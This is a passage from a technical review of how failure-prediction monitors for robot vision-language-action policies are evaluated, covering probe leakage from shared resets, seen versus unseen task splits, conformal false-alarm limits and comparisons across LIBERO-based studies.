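Testing on jitter rules out little else, because the tasks, resets and seed are the same as in fitting. The objects start in the same places, a jittered run may pass through many of the same scenes, and failures in a given task may again come late. Jitter also damages the image, so a general response to poor images could carry over. Mahato and Ren likewise conclude that the result weakens the narrowest shortcut explanation but leaves shared image damage and task progress as possible explanations.

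The logistic probe's AUROC fell by 0.283, while the mean-difference direction's fell by only 0.019, from 0.654 to 0.635. The direction is computed from just two averages, so it has little capacity to memorise particular runs. When Mahato and Ren added the successful jittered runs as negatives, the direction scored 0.731 and the probe 0.725. Most of the probe's advantage under occlusion thus came from something that did not carry over to jitter. This may have been specific to the rectangle or to the recorded trajectories. The experiment cannot distinguish the two, because jitter changes both the image and, through the policy's actions, the robot's path.

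Colour shift produced no failures in 100 runs. Without failures there are no positive steps, so AUROC is undefined and the condition cannot test the predictor. The result is also hard to reconcile with the clean condition, in which the same policy failed 43 of 100 runs from the same starting states. Distorting the colours would have had to prevent all 43 failures, so a fault in the logging or in the setting of the colour shift seems more likely.

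### Warnings, windows and layers

Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in clean runs. A warning starts after two consecutive scores above the threshold, lasts three steps, and is followed by a five-step pause. The layer-16 probe gave 3.32 warnings per clean run, and the other monitors and layers gave between 3.97 and 6.05.

The study presents this as evidence that a monitor can rank steps well and still often interrupt normal operation. That general point is right, but the figure of 3.32 follows largely from the threshold rule, which places 5% of clean steps above the threshold whether or not the score is related to failure. The study also set the threshold and counted the warnings on the same runs, so 3.32 is not an estimate for new runs. Some of these warnings may also be correct, since "clean" refers to the image and many clean runs fail.

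Under occlusion, when warnings triggered the dummy action, the layer-16 probe's lead time was 182 steps. The labels used to fit the probe marked only the last 20 steps before a failure as positive, so a warning that early is a false alarm under those labels. It might still be useful to an operator, but the AUROC of 0.972 does not count it as correct.

The study used K = 20 for fitting and K = 15 for evaluation, so Mahato and Ren labelled steps 16 to 20 before a failure as positive when they trained the probe and as negative when they scored it. In a 520-step run these five steps make up about 1% of the negatives, so AUROC would fall by only 0.01 even if all five outranked every positive. AUPRC could fall much more, because only 16 steps are positive and five negatives ranked above them would lower precision considerably. An apparently earlier version of the appendix gives a single 15-step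 window. It already describes the result as decodability in the logged runs and not as generalisation to held-out tasks.

The logger infers failure times from the positions of the objects, the arm and the gripper, and nobody checked them by hand. A robot may be beyond recovery long before the logger records a stall. Rogers and colleagues estimated the chance of recovery in their own runs by restoring saved states and letting the policy try again four times from each. They found that 83% of the sudden rises in their monitor's predicted failure probability came after this estimate had dropped to 10% or less. A probe trained to recognise the last 20 steps before a logged failure could therefore be accurate but give its warning too late for the robot to recover.

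The choice of layers adds some uncertainty. Mahato and Ren tested 3 of the 32 layers and found no record of any rule for choosing them during the early exploratory runs. They therefore report all three and do not present layer 16 as an independent choice. The logger recorded one layer at a time, so each layer's score comes from a separate set of runs. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

### Control tasks for probes

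Language researchers faced a similar problem with probes some years earlier. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that predicts a word's part of speech shows that the network represents parts of speech, or only that the probe has learned the task. They trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each distinct word in the vocabulary was given a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

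On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the random tags. A small neural network with one hidden layer was almost equally accurate on the real tags, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a check on probes, and notes that when it is low, one cannot tell whether the probe relied on spurious features.

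A probe can learn the control task only because the same words appear in the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang give the maximum accuracy as the share of test words seen in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. In Mahato and Ren's study, every test reset appears in the fitting data, so memorisation alone could reach the highest possible accuracy. Mahato and Ren cite Hewitt and Liang but report no control task.

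A control for the OpenVLA probe would have to deal with time as well as resets. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) dealt with a similar timing problem in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. Their probe reads a language model's activations at each token of a written chain of reasoning and predicts whether inserting that activation into a run that answers directly would produce the right answer. Early positions in the chain succeed more often, so the probe could score well by working out the position. To test this, they shuffled the real labels among different questions at the same position and refitted the probe. For one model, the mean AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836 with the real labels and 0.552 with the shuffled ones, so position explained little of the score.

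For the OpenVLA probe, an analyst could likewise shuffle the labels among runs at the same step number. If most failed runs time out at the same step, shuffling would change few labels and the control probe would score nearly as high as the real one, which would show that the step number is enough to predict the labels. To test for memorised runs, the analyst could adapt the random-label test for resets: assign each stored state a random failure time and label the steps before it as positive. A high score could then come only from recognising the reset and the stage of the run.

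A high control score would show that the probe could have relied on recognition, but not whether it did or how much to subtract from 0.972. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe reached 74.48% on random tags, although its other experiments had pointed to good selectivity. It traces the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that the activations contain nothing that helps with the random labels. Robot activations do contain such information, since Grant and colleagues could identify the task from them almost perfectly.

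### Decodable information and information in use

Even when a probe passes its controls, it does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing information from the activations of the language model BERT and checking whether its word predictions got worse. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing fine-grained parts of speech, which were about as easy to decode, cut it from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much BERT depended on it.

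Bhardwaj and colleagues got a similar result for a robot policy. They shifted π0.5's activations along the direction their probe used to measure progress. The change did not persist into later layers, and the robot's actions did not become more like those of a later stage. They tested only one direction at one layer, so other interventions might work.

Mahato and Ren recorded activations without altering them, and say that a high score does not identify a mechanism of failure. This limitation matters less for a monitor, which can use a signal that the policy ignores as long as the signal keeps accompanying failure in new runs. Shared resets leave that condition untested.

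### What a separability claim is worth

The results support only the claim that a linear function of OpenVLA's activations can mark the steps before a logged failure, in runs that share tasks, resets and seed with the fitting data. Computing this signal takes one weighted sum per step and no second model. The result is useful to know before spending money on new runs, because if the probe had scored near 0.5 even on familiar resets, there would be little reason to test it on unfamiliar ones. Its good score justifies a harder test, such as the one with disjoint resets that Mahato and Ren propose.

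The study contains no test on disjoint resets, so nobody knows how much of the 0.972 is inflation. Scores were lower under jitter and after interruptions, but those tests changed other things too, so the drops do not measure the inflation. Rogers and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.80 for OpenVLA activations on 95 held-out runs, but the gap between the two scores does not measure it either. They predicted the final outcome of the run instead of a short window before failure, read a different layer, used all ten tasks and left the images unaltered. *SAFE* tests on unseen tasks, but it scores whole runs, so its results are not directly comparable with the 0.972.

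A first estimate may need no new simulation. Mahato and Ren point out that their logger stored the activations and failure times, so anyone with the files could refit the probe with a single window length. An analyst could also use the files to split the data by reset, fitting the probe on 15 of the 20 starting states in each task and testing it on the other five. That would leave about 21 failed test runs at the observed failure rate, which is too few for a precise figure but probably enough to distinguish a score near 0.97 from one near 0.7.

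The main objection to publishing such a result as separability is that readers may drop the qualification. The title uses the phrase "early warning signals", which Mahato and Ren define narrowly as a score associated with steps in a fixed window before a logged failure. Four months later, Rogers and colleagues cited the study as demonstrating that internal activations can provide early warning signals, without mentioning the shared resets.

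## The case for testing on new runs of the same tasks

Mahato and Ren treated shared tasks and resets as a limit on what they could claim. For an operator whose robot repeats ten tasks in one cell, though, sharing tasks between the fitting and test data is not a flaw. The robot will keep doing those tasks, so the monitor may as well use information about which ones usually fail. Keeping them out of the fitting data would test the monitor on unfamiliar tasks, which the operator does not expect the robot to perform.

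### Matching the test to the use

Every test score estimates performance on some population of future runs. The argument for same-task testing is that researchers should draw test runs from the population the monitor will be used on, and that a harder test is not necessarily better. A harder test can even favour a monitor that would perform worse on that population.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several monitors on LIBERO-10 runs of the VLA π0.5. Each monitor's score is the share of failures it catches at or before the moment of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On new runs of tasks used in fitting, a simple method that checks whether a step's activations lie closer to past failures or past successes scored 85.7%. The paper's own monitor, VLA-TUG,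 scored 75.1%, though it scored higher than the simple method on unseen tasks. An operator with a fixed set of tasks who chose by the unseen-task score would therefore have picked the monitor that did worse on those tasks. The simple method's lead is uncertain, because the two scores had standard deviations of 4.1 and 12.5 points, respectively, across splits.

A monitor for fixed tasks is also easy to retrain. VLA-TUG trains in 6.8 seconds on one graphics card, and having an AI model label the videos costs about one cent per failed run. If the operator adds an eleventh task to the cell, they can record runs of it and refit the monitor instead of relying on the old one to transfer. Recording the runs takes more work; Podolinsky and colleagues needed 399 runs of eight tasks on a real arm, 254 of them failures.

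The test has to match the conditions in which the monitor will be used, as well as the tasks. π0.5 rarely fails on ordinary LIBERO-10, so Podolinsky and colleagues mixed 250 ordinary runs with 250 in which something blocks the main camera's view, and got 110 failures. If all 110 came from the blocked runs, a monitor that detected only the obstruction would have an AUROC of 0.82, because 250 of the 390 successes would rank below every failure and the other 140 would tie with them. Any failures among the ordinary runs would lower that figure. The score would be fair for a robot cell where something blocks the camera half the time, but misleading for one where the view is always clear.

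### How robot studies divide their runs

Many researchers build a separate monitor for each task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such monitor, FAIL-Detect, which learns what a policy's inputs look like when the task goes well and raises an alarm when new inputs look improbable. FIPER, from Römer and colleagues, combines a similar novelty score with a measure of how widely the policy's sampled actions scatter, and raises an alarm only when both are high. Both methods need successful examples of the task but no recorded failures.

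Other monitors cover several tasks at once. *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes three numbers over a sliding window of 30 steps: how varied the actions are, how well each action predicts the next, and how closely the actions are related to changes in the observed state. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the policy's features lie from those of its training data and how much its successive plans disagree, and raises an alarm if either score is too high.

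| Study | Runs for fitting | Runs for setting the threshold | Runs for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | 50 successes per simulated task, 10 per real task | The same runs | 300 to 800 per simulated task, 20 per real task |
| Yang and colleagues | 70% of runs | The successes among the fitting runs | 30% of runs |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | 65% of runs of seen tasks, plus 15% for validation | 10% | 10%, plus all runs of unseen tasks |
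| Seligmann and colleagues | None (they use the policy's training data) | 20 successes | The rest of about 80 runs per policy |

Yang and colleagues split the runs before cutting them into windows, so that near-identical windows never land on both sides of the split. They keep the proportion of failures equal on the two sides. Podolinsky and colleagues also assign each whole run to one side. Neither description of the split mentions starting states or environment seeds, so the two sides may share them.

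Yang and colleagues recorded 950 LIBERO-10 runs with π0.5. If those runs began from the suite's 500 or so stored states, at least 450 of them repeated a start. About two thirds of the test runs would then share a start with a run used to fit the predictor, assuming the starts were used as evenly as possible. Because π0.5 samples its actions, the predictor could learn from a shared start how difficult that reset is, but not the outcome of the test run.

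Podolinsky and colleagues have 500 LIBERO-10 runs per policy, just enough to use each stored state once. If the ordinary and blocked runs instead used the same 25 starts per task, about 65% of the test runs on seen tasks would share a start with a run in the fitting data. For both studies, a list of the state number used in each run would show whether runs shared starts.

Römer and colleagues changed the objects or the layout in 1,090 of their 1,540 test runs, for example the size of the blocks, the shape of the rope or the position of the chair. Because of these changes, those runs cannot be exact replays of the successful runs used to build the monitor, but they also don't test the ordinary operation of a fixed cell.

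Same-task tests can also fail to distinguish good monitors from one another. Yang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. On familiar tasks and policies, all but one of the methods scored within 0.07 of each other. An operator who will never change the robot or its tasks can accept that result and choose the cheapest monitor, but the result is of little use to someone who expects changes.

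### What a false-alarm limit covers

Conformal calibration provides the best technical argument for same-task testing. Its limit on false alarms holds only if new successful runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, and the natural way to meet that requirement is to calibrate on the tasks and conditions where the predictor will be used. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore state their guarantees only for held-out runs of seen tasks.

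Such a limit takes a fair number of runs, because with n successful calibration runs, a fixed threshold cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/(n + 1). Römer and colleagues had ten runs for each real task, which allow a limit of about 9% at best. A limit of 1% takes 99 runs. Seligmann and colleagues set a 5% limit from 20 runs, which puts the threshold at or near the highest calibration score, so one run with an unusually high score can raise it too far. On a block-handling task with π0.5, their feature-distance score had an AUPRC of 0.73 but caught only 3% of failures at the resulting threshold.

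The calibration runs should also be new to the monitor. Yang and colleagues calibrate on the same runs they used to train their monitor, so they do not claim an exact limit. Römer and colleagues also use one set for both because it worked well in their experiments, though they acknowledge that their guarantee strictly requires separate sets. The false-alarm limits they set averaged 5.5%, but the two kinds of threshold with the guarantee flagged 13% and 16% of successful test runs. The reuse and the changed test conditions could each explain the excess. Their main results come from a more sensitive threshold that has no guarantee and flagged 35% of successful runs.

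Podolinsky and colleagues add a limit on missed failures. They use Learn-then-Test, which accepts a threshold only if exact binomial tests on the calibration runs rule out both a false-alarm rate above α and an early detection rate below β. With probability at least 90%, every accepted threshold meets both targets. If no threshold passes, the method abstains.

They tried this on 218 tasks from the LIBERO-X benchmark, with about ten runs each. For α = 20% and β = 35%, the method accepted a threshold in 7 of 14 splits. In all seven, new runs of the seen tasks met both targets, with 10% false alarms and 58% of failures caught in time on average. Ordinary conformal thresholds met the 20% false-alarm limit in only 8 of the 14 splits. Podolinsky and colleagues warn that such methods can give a false sense of safety, but this result is close to what ordinary conformal calibration guarantees, which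 is that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit on average over calibration sets. The average here was 19.2%.

Even a valid pair of limits leaves the meaning of an alarm dependent on where the robot works. If a share π of runs fail, the share of alarms that are correct is at least

βπ / (βπ + α(1 − π))

About 58% of the LIBERO-X runs failed, so with α = 20% and β = 35%, at least 71% of alarms are correct. In a cell where 10% of runs fail, the same limits guarantee only that at least 16% of alarms are correct. An operator therefore needs to know the cell's own failure rate before deciding how to respond to an alarm.

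Suppose that every run starts from one of fifty stored states. If the starting states of the calibration and test runs are drawn at random from those fifty, the runs are exchangeable, and the limit is valid for further runs drawn the same way. It may not hold for runs that start from a new state if the monitor was trained on runs from the original fifty.

The earlier example of hard and easy resets shows how large the difference can be. A monitor that has learned the difficulty of every stored reset can raise an alarm on every hard one. Only 10% of successes come from hard resets, so calibration on the stored resets gives a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the monitor cannot detect the difficulty of new resets, it classifies half of them as hard at random, and the false-alarm rate rises to 50%.

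A stored list of states can support a broader limit if the states were drawn at random from the operating range and the monitor was fitted on runs from other states. The analyst would then calibrate on at most one successful run per state, because several runs from the same state are not exchangeable with a run from a new state.

### Patients, recordings and maps

Medical researchers argued over the same choice in 2017. Saeb and colleagues compared two ways of splitting a public set of smartphone recordings from 30 people performing six activities, such as walking and sitting. When they put some of each person's recordings in the fitting data and some in the test data, a classifier got 2% of recordings wrong, however many parts they divided the data into. When they kept all of a person's recordings together, the error was 27% with half the people in the fitting data and 7% with 29 of the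 30.

They also reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. The median error was 5.8% in the 28 studies where researchers split the data by recording and 14.2% in the 34 where they split it by person. The studies covered different conditions and sensors, so the gap does not measure the inflation, though inflation probably accounts for some of it.

The fall from 27% to 7% is also an argument for testing on new runs of the same tasks. Holding out half the people removes leakage but leaves only fifteen to train the classifier. Part of the 27% comes from that small training set, and a product trained on all thirty people would do better. Likewise, a robot study that holds out three of ten tasks tests a monitor trained on seven, while the operator would install one trained on all ten.

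In their 2017 reply, Little and colleagues questioned whether splitting by person should be the general rule. Cross-validation assumes that the fitting and test data follow the same distribution. If people differ enough from one another, leaving whole people out breaks that assumption, and the estimated error can be too high for a classifier that will be used on people included in the fitting data. Saeb and colleagues had also said that the choice of split should depend on the intended use, but they mainly had diagnosis in mind, where the classifier is always applied to new patients.

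In a fixed robot cell, a task is like a patient already under care, and a run from a new reset is like a new recording of that patient. By this analogy, the clinical dispute supports using the same tasks for fitting and testing, but not the same resets when the next reset will be new.

In one map-making study, strict hold-out gave the worse estimate of accuracy. Ecologists often use measurements at scattered points to predict quantities such as plant biomass across a region. Neighbouring points resemble each other, so some researchers test a map by holding out whole blocks of land, a method called spatial cross-validation. In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) tested this method in a numerical experiment on a large biomass map whose true accuracy they could compute. Ordinary random cross-validation came closer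 to the true accuracy than spatial cross-validation did.

Holding out blocks forces the model to predict far from any measurement. If most of the finished map lies close to a measurement, the spatial test overstates the map's error. Similarly, if a monitor for known tasks will be used on layouts that fall between those in its fitting data, a test that removes this similarity is too pessimistic.

Wadoux and colleagues also found that ordinary cross-validation performed poorly when the measurements were strongly clustered, though spatial cross-validation did worse still. Their remedy is to choose test locations at random from the whole mapped area, which gives an unbiased estimate whether or not neighbouring points are alike. For a robot, the equivalent is to draw starting states at random from the full operating range and run the policy from each. Fifty stored states from one corner of that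 range are a clustered sample, and no way of dividing them adds states from the rest of the range.

### New starts within a familiar range

Same-task testing is sound when deployment draws new starting states from a known range and the test does the same. On a real robot, starting states often vary without planning because a person puts the objects back by hand. In a simulator, researchers have to arrange new starting states, because the standard procedure is to load stored ones. If the monitor was fitted on runs from those stored states, a test that replays them supports a claim about those states only. The difference can be large in LIBERO, where Allada and colleagues tested a controller without a camera and found that it did far worse once they redrew the target's position.

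That controller was built to exploit stored positions, but ordinary policies also rely on familiar layouts. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings of the LIBERO tasks. Models' success rates fell from over 90% in standard runs to 0% under the changed conditions. Some models still made the same grasping movement after the experimenters replaced the target with an unrelated object, and their actions stayed the same when the instruction was garbled. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised action sequences and layouts from training.

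Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *LIBERO-Plus*, which varies seven factors, including object layout, camera angle, lighting and the arm's starting position. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, with some of the largest drops coming from changes to the camera angle and the arm's starting position. Rewording the instruction had little effect, and further experiments suggested that the models often did not use it at all.

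Both studies measure memory in the policy, which comes from the demonstrations that trained it. Memory in the monitor comes from the runs used to fit the monitor, and it can exist without memory in the policy. For example, a policy may handle every layout in its range equally well on average, while a monitor scores highly because it has memorized which stored resets went badly. The policy's memory can also raise the score of a monitor that was fitted without any failures. If the policy fails on unfamiliar layouts, an alarm on such a layout is a correct prediction and involves no leakage.

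The feature-distance score of Seligmann and colleagues is a monitor of the second kind, because it measures how far the current situation is from the policy's training data. On LIBERO-Plus, its average AUPRC was 0.64 for π0.5 and 0.87 for a smaller policy, X-VLA. Their check on whether successive plans agree, which doesn't use the training data, scored 0.75 and 0.96 on the same runs. Unfamiliarity is therefore a useful sign of failure in these policies, but disagreement between successive plans was a better one.

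To measure the monitor's memorization separately, an experimenter would keep the policy and the range of layouts fixed, then compare the monitor's scores on the resets it was fitted on and on new resets from the same range. Both sets should be equally familiar to the policy on average, so a lower score on the new resets would suggest that the monitor had memorized the old ones. Moving the objects outside the policy's training range would also change the failure rate, so a lower score could come from that change or from the monitor's memorization. In the extreme case of LIBERO-PRO, success falls to 0%, and AUROC is undefined because no successful runs remain.

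## The case for testing on tasks the monitor has not seen

A general-purpose robot policy accepts any written instruction, so its user may ask for a task that nobody has recorded. The policy would lose much of its appeal if someone first had to collect successes and failures of each new task and refit the monitor. *SAFE* therefore aims for one monitor that works on all tasks, including those with no recorded runs. Testing this requires keeping all runs of some tasks out of the fitting data.

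Testing only on familiar tasks can also hide a fault in monitors that treat any departure from past successes as a sign of failure. Every image of a new task is such a departure, even when the policy is doing well. *SAFE* reports experiments on SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes copy real-robot recordings. Seven of the eight monitors fitted to past runs had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90 on new runs of familiar tasks, but between 0.53 and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks.

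### Holding out three tasks of ten

People who train a single monitor for many tasks hope that failures look alike across those tasks. *SAFE* supports this with a plot of activations from π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs its actions as tokens, on LIBERO-10. Failing runs of different tasks end up in one region of the plot, which the paper calls the "failure zone". When this policy fails, the arm typically moves erratically and leaves the camera's view, which looks much the same in every task. The pattern is weaker for OpenVLA, which tends to freeze or shake in many different positions, so its failures form scattered clusters. For π0-FAST on a real arm, the plot shows no clear separation.

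The paper fits two monitors to the activations. SAFE-MLP keeps the running total described earlier. SAFE-LSTM passes the activations through a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the earlier steps forward, and outputs a score s_t between 0 and 1. Each step of a run with outcome y adds this to its training loss:

−[y log s_t + (1 − y) log(1 − s_t)]

Both monitors have only one or two layers, to limit how much they can memorise.

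*SAFE* uses 50 runs of each LIBERO-10 task. It holds out three tasks, which gives 150 unseen runs, and splits the 350 runs of the other seven into 210 (60%) for fitting and 140 for validation. Each run probably starts from its own stored state, in which case the validation score on the seven seen tasks benefits from shared tasks but not from shared resets. To stop run length from revealing the outcome, *SAFE* compares all runs of a task at the step where the shortest one ends.

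The 140 validation runs used for the seen-task score are also used to tune the monitors and set the alarm threshold. For OpenVLA, the search covers 36 combinations of settings for each of the two SAFE monitors, and the best of 36 noisy scores is probably a little too high. Tuning is less likely to have inflated the unseen-task scores, but *SAFE* lists a single best setting per monitor and policy while repeating the experiment with three divisions of the tasks. If the search combined the three divisions, runs of a task held out in one division were used to choose the settings for another.

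| Monitor | Four simulated settings, average (seen / unseen) | SimplerEnv (seen / unseen) | Real arm (seen / unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.823 / 0.770 | 0.889 / 0.801 | 0.773 / 0.587 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.814 / 0.780 | 0.895 / 0.848 | 0.868 / 0.642 |
| Cosine k-NN | 0.813 / 0.739 | 0.902 / 0.713 | 0.802 / 0.595 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 / 0.675 | 0.884 / 0.528 | 0.755 / 0.539 |

The last two monitors in the table compare a step's activations with those of past failures and successes. Cosine k-NN compares them with their nearest stored neighbours. Mahalanobis distance measures how far they are from the centre of each group, scaled by the group's spread in each direction. Mahalanobis distance does about as well as the SAFE monitors on SimplerEnv tasks it has seen, but is close to chance on tasks it has not seen.

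With SAFE's alarm thresholds, false-alarm rates on unseen tasks stayed near the chosen level for OpenVLA on LIBERO and for SimplerEnv, but exceeded it in the other three settings.

### Larger falls in later studies

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActProbe* that the transfer is weak because a VLA's activations mix the look of the scene with what the policy is doing, so a probe fitted to them learns the training scenes. Their monitor, ActProbe, uses the policy's planned actions instead of activations or images. Policies such as π0 plan actions in chunks, and successive chunks overlap. ActProbe measures how much two successive chunks disagree where they overlap, and how large the newest chunk's movements are. A small recurrent network combines these two numbers with the step number and an encoding of the instruction.

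Huang and colleagues score each run by the monitor's highest value in the first quarter of the run. With π0 on LIBERO-10, SAFE-LSTM's AUROC falls from 0.782 on seen tasks to 0.592 on unseen ones, while ActProbe's falls from 0.801 to 0.714. In all four settings with unseen-task scores, ActProbe's is the highest.

However, the seen-task and unseen-task figures come from separately fitted versions of each monitor. Huang and colleagues fit one version on runs of all ten tasks for the seen-task test, and another on runs of seven for the unseen-task test. The second version has 30% less training data and has not seen the test tasks, and either difference could lower its score.

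Run length may also affect these scores. If "the first quarter" means a quarter of each run's own length, a failed run of 520 steps contributes 130 steps, while a success that ends at step 260 contributes 65. The highest of 130 values tends to exceed the highest of 65, and the longer run also reaches higher step numbers, which ActProbe takes as an input. Over whole runs of OpenVLA, ActProbe reaches an AUROC of 0.991 on unseen tasks, about what a predictor that used only elapsed time would achieve on LIBERO.

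How much a monitor's accuracy changes on unseen tasks also depends heavily on the study. Three studies have now tested cosine k-NN on OpenVLA and LIBERO-10 with held-out tasks. In *SAFE*, its AUROC rises from 0.671 to 0.695 on unseen tasks. In Huang and colleagues' first-quarter test, its AUROC falls from 0.721 to 0.420. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), its balanced accuracy falls from 0.758 to 0.639. The studies use different measures and fitting runs, and they probably held out different tasks. The rise in *SAFE* and the fall of 0.30 in Huang and colleagues' test cannot both describe how well the method transfers in general.

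Park and colleagues look for better transfer in the training labels. Where SAFE's losses count every step of a failed run as a failure, their monitor compares a failed run with a successful one and looks only at the highest score in each. With m as a required margin, the loss for the pair is

max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

This loss alone would not stop a monitor from recognising tasks. If the failed run comes from a hard task and the successful run from an easy one, the monitor can satisfy the loss by giving every step of the hard task a high score. A second loss makes that harder by finding the step where a failed run's score rises most sharply and requiring the average score to be higher after that step than before it. A constant score for the task cannot meet this requirement. Park and colleagues report that the resulting monitor beats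 the alternatives on both seen and unseen tasks.

### New tasks, new combinations and new skills

Holding out tasks at random does not control how unfamiliar they are. Podolinsky and colleagues control this with the 218 LIBERO-X tasks, run with a VLA called GR00T. They label each task with a skill, such as stacking or pushing a button, and a signature, which combines the skill with the kind of object, its relation to a landmark and the length of the task. One split holds out 43 tasks whose skills and signatures may still occur in the fitting data. Another holds out 56 tasks with unfamiliar signatures, and a third holds out each of eight skills in turn.

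The table shows the share of failures that each monitor catches in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that raised timely alarms in failed runs at the same rate as false alarms in successful runs would score 20%. STAC, the only method in the table that does not learn from past runs, measures disagreement between successive plans.

| What is new in the test tasks | VLA-TUG (seen / unseen) | SAFE-LSTM (seen / unseen) | Mahalanobis (seen / unseen) | STAC (seen / unseen) |
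|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 67.9 / 40.2% | 64.6 / 40.4% | 69.6 / 30.6% | 21.0 / 28.0% |
| The signature | 67.0 / 47.0% | 64.7 / 41.2% | 64.4 / 22.3% | 25.6 / 28.7% |
| The skill | 67.8 / 39.0% | 62.5 / 30.1% | 71.2 / 15.9% | 24.6 / 21.5% |

Mahalanobis distance gets steadily worse as the test tasks become less familiar, and its score falls below 20% on new skills. VLA-TUG keeps far more of its score, but it does better on new signatures than on new tasks, even though Podolinsky and colleagues designed the new-task split to be the mildest. The splits contain different test tasks, some of which may be easier to monitor, so the scores do not isolate the effect of novelty.

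False alarms also rise on unseen tasks, where ordinary conformal thresholds set for a 20% false-alarm rate flagged 37% of successful runs. Learn-then-Test flagged 16% in the seven splits where it accepted a threshold, and it met the 20% target in five of them. But it missed more failures, catching 37% in time on unseen tasks, while the ordinary thresholds caught 62%, averaged over all 14 splits.

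### Comparing fitted monitors with unfitted scores

The change in accuracy from seen to unseen tasks reflects both the monitor's lack of experience with the unseen tasks and how hard those tasks happen to be to monitor. Scores that learn nothing from past runs help to separate the two. *SAFE* tests one such score, "max prob", which is the negative log-probability of the least likely token in the policy's current action. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, its AUROC rises from 0.613 on seen tasks to 0.694 on unseen ones. Past runs were used only to choose whether to add the score up over time, and that choice favoured the seen tasks. The rise must therefore come from the test runs themselves, either because failures in the unseen tasks were easier to detect with this score or by chance.

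A fitted monitor's change can be compared with the change in unfitted scores on the same split:

adjusted change = (fitted unseen − fitted seen) − (unfitted unseen − unfitted seen)

Economists call this a difference in differences. It assumes that, without the benefit of familiar tasks, the fitted monitor's accuracy would have changed as much as that of the unfitted scores.

SAFE-MLP's AUROC on OpenVLA rises from 0.727 on seen tasks to 0.735 on unseen ones, but all nine unfitted scores for OpenVLA also rise, by 0.037 on average. After adjusting for that average rise, SAFE-MLP's AUROC falls by about 0.03. The monitor may therefore have gained a little from familiar tasks, and easier test tasks may have hidden that gain.

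The same calculation works for the other settings in *SAFE*. The table gives the unadjusted change in AUROC from seen to unseen tasks. The unfitted scores use token probabilities, the spread of resampled actions or the agreement between successive plans, depending on what each policy outputs.

| Policy and setting | Unfitted scores, mean (range) | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
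| OpenVLA, LIBERO | +0.037 (+0.002 to +0.075) | +0.022 | +0.008 | −0.032 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | +0.027 (−0.043 to +0.163) | −0.085 | −0.096 | −0.098 |
| π0, LIBERO | +0.011 (−0.041 to +0.081) | −0.059 | −0.002 | −0.028 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | +0.007 (−0.074 to +0.054) | −0.087 | −0.047 | −0.356 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | −0.054 (−0.072 to −0.043) | −0.186 | −0.226 | −0.216 |

The fitted monitor does worse than the average unfitted score in all fifteen comparisons, though these are not independent because monitors in the same row share runs and splits. The adjusted falls range from about 0.01 to 0.36, so fitting on the test tasks helps some monitors far more than others.

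Huang and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. With π0 on LIBERO, the unfitted plan-agreement score falls only from 0.653 to 0.652 on unseen tasks. Almost all of SAFE-LSTM's fall of 0.190 therefore remains after adjusting for that change, though some of it may come from the smaller fitting set. With π0.5 on RoboCasa, ActProbe rises by 0.038 on unseen tasks, but the unfitted score rises by 0.037, so ActProbe's apparent improvement could reflect easier test tasks.

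The adjustment is only as reliable as the unfitted scores it uses. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, these scores disagree enough that SAFE-LSTM's adjusted fall ranges from 0.04 to 0.25, depending on which one is the reference. A score near chance is a poor reference because it barely responds to how visible the failures are, and most of the unfitted scores on the real arm are near chance. Calculating an error bar for the adjusted change would require the results of each split, because a fitted and an unfitted score may rise and fall together from split to split.

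Even a precise adjusted fall would not measure leakage alone. A monitor fitted on a task learns how often the task fails, but it may also learn what failure looks like there, such as a lid sliding off a pot. The real-arm experiment separates the two to some extent. *SAFE* uses 30 successes and 30 failures of each of its 13 tasks, so knowing the task alone gives an AUROC of about 0.5. SAFE-MLP still falls from 0.868 on seen tasks to 0.642 on unseen ones. The lost score must have come from something other than the tasks' failure rates, perhaps signs of failure specific to each task, or repeated starting positions and recording conditions. Task-specific signs of failure would be useful to an operator who keeps the same tasks. For a claim about new tasks, the source doesn't matter, because the monitor loses that part of its score either way.

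### The same task, seen and unseen

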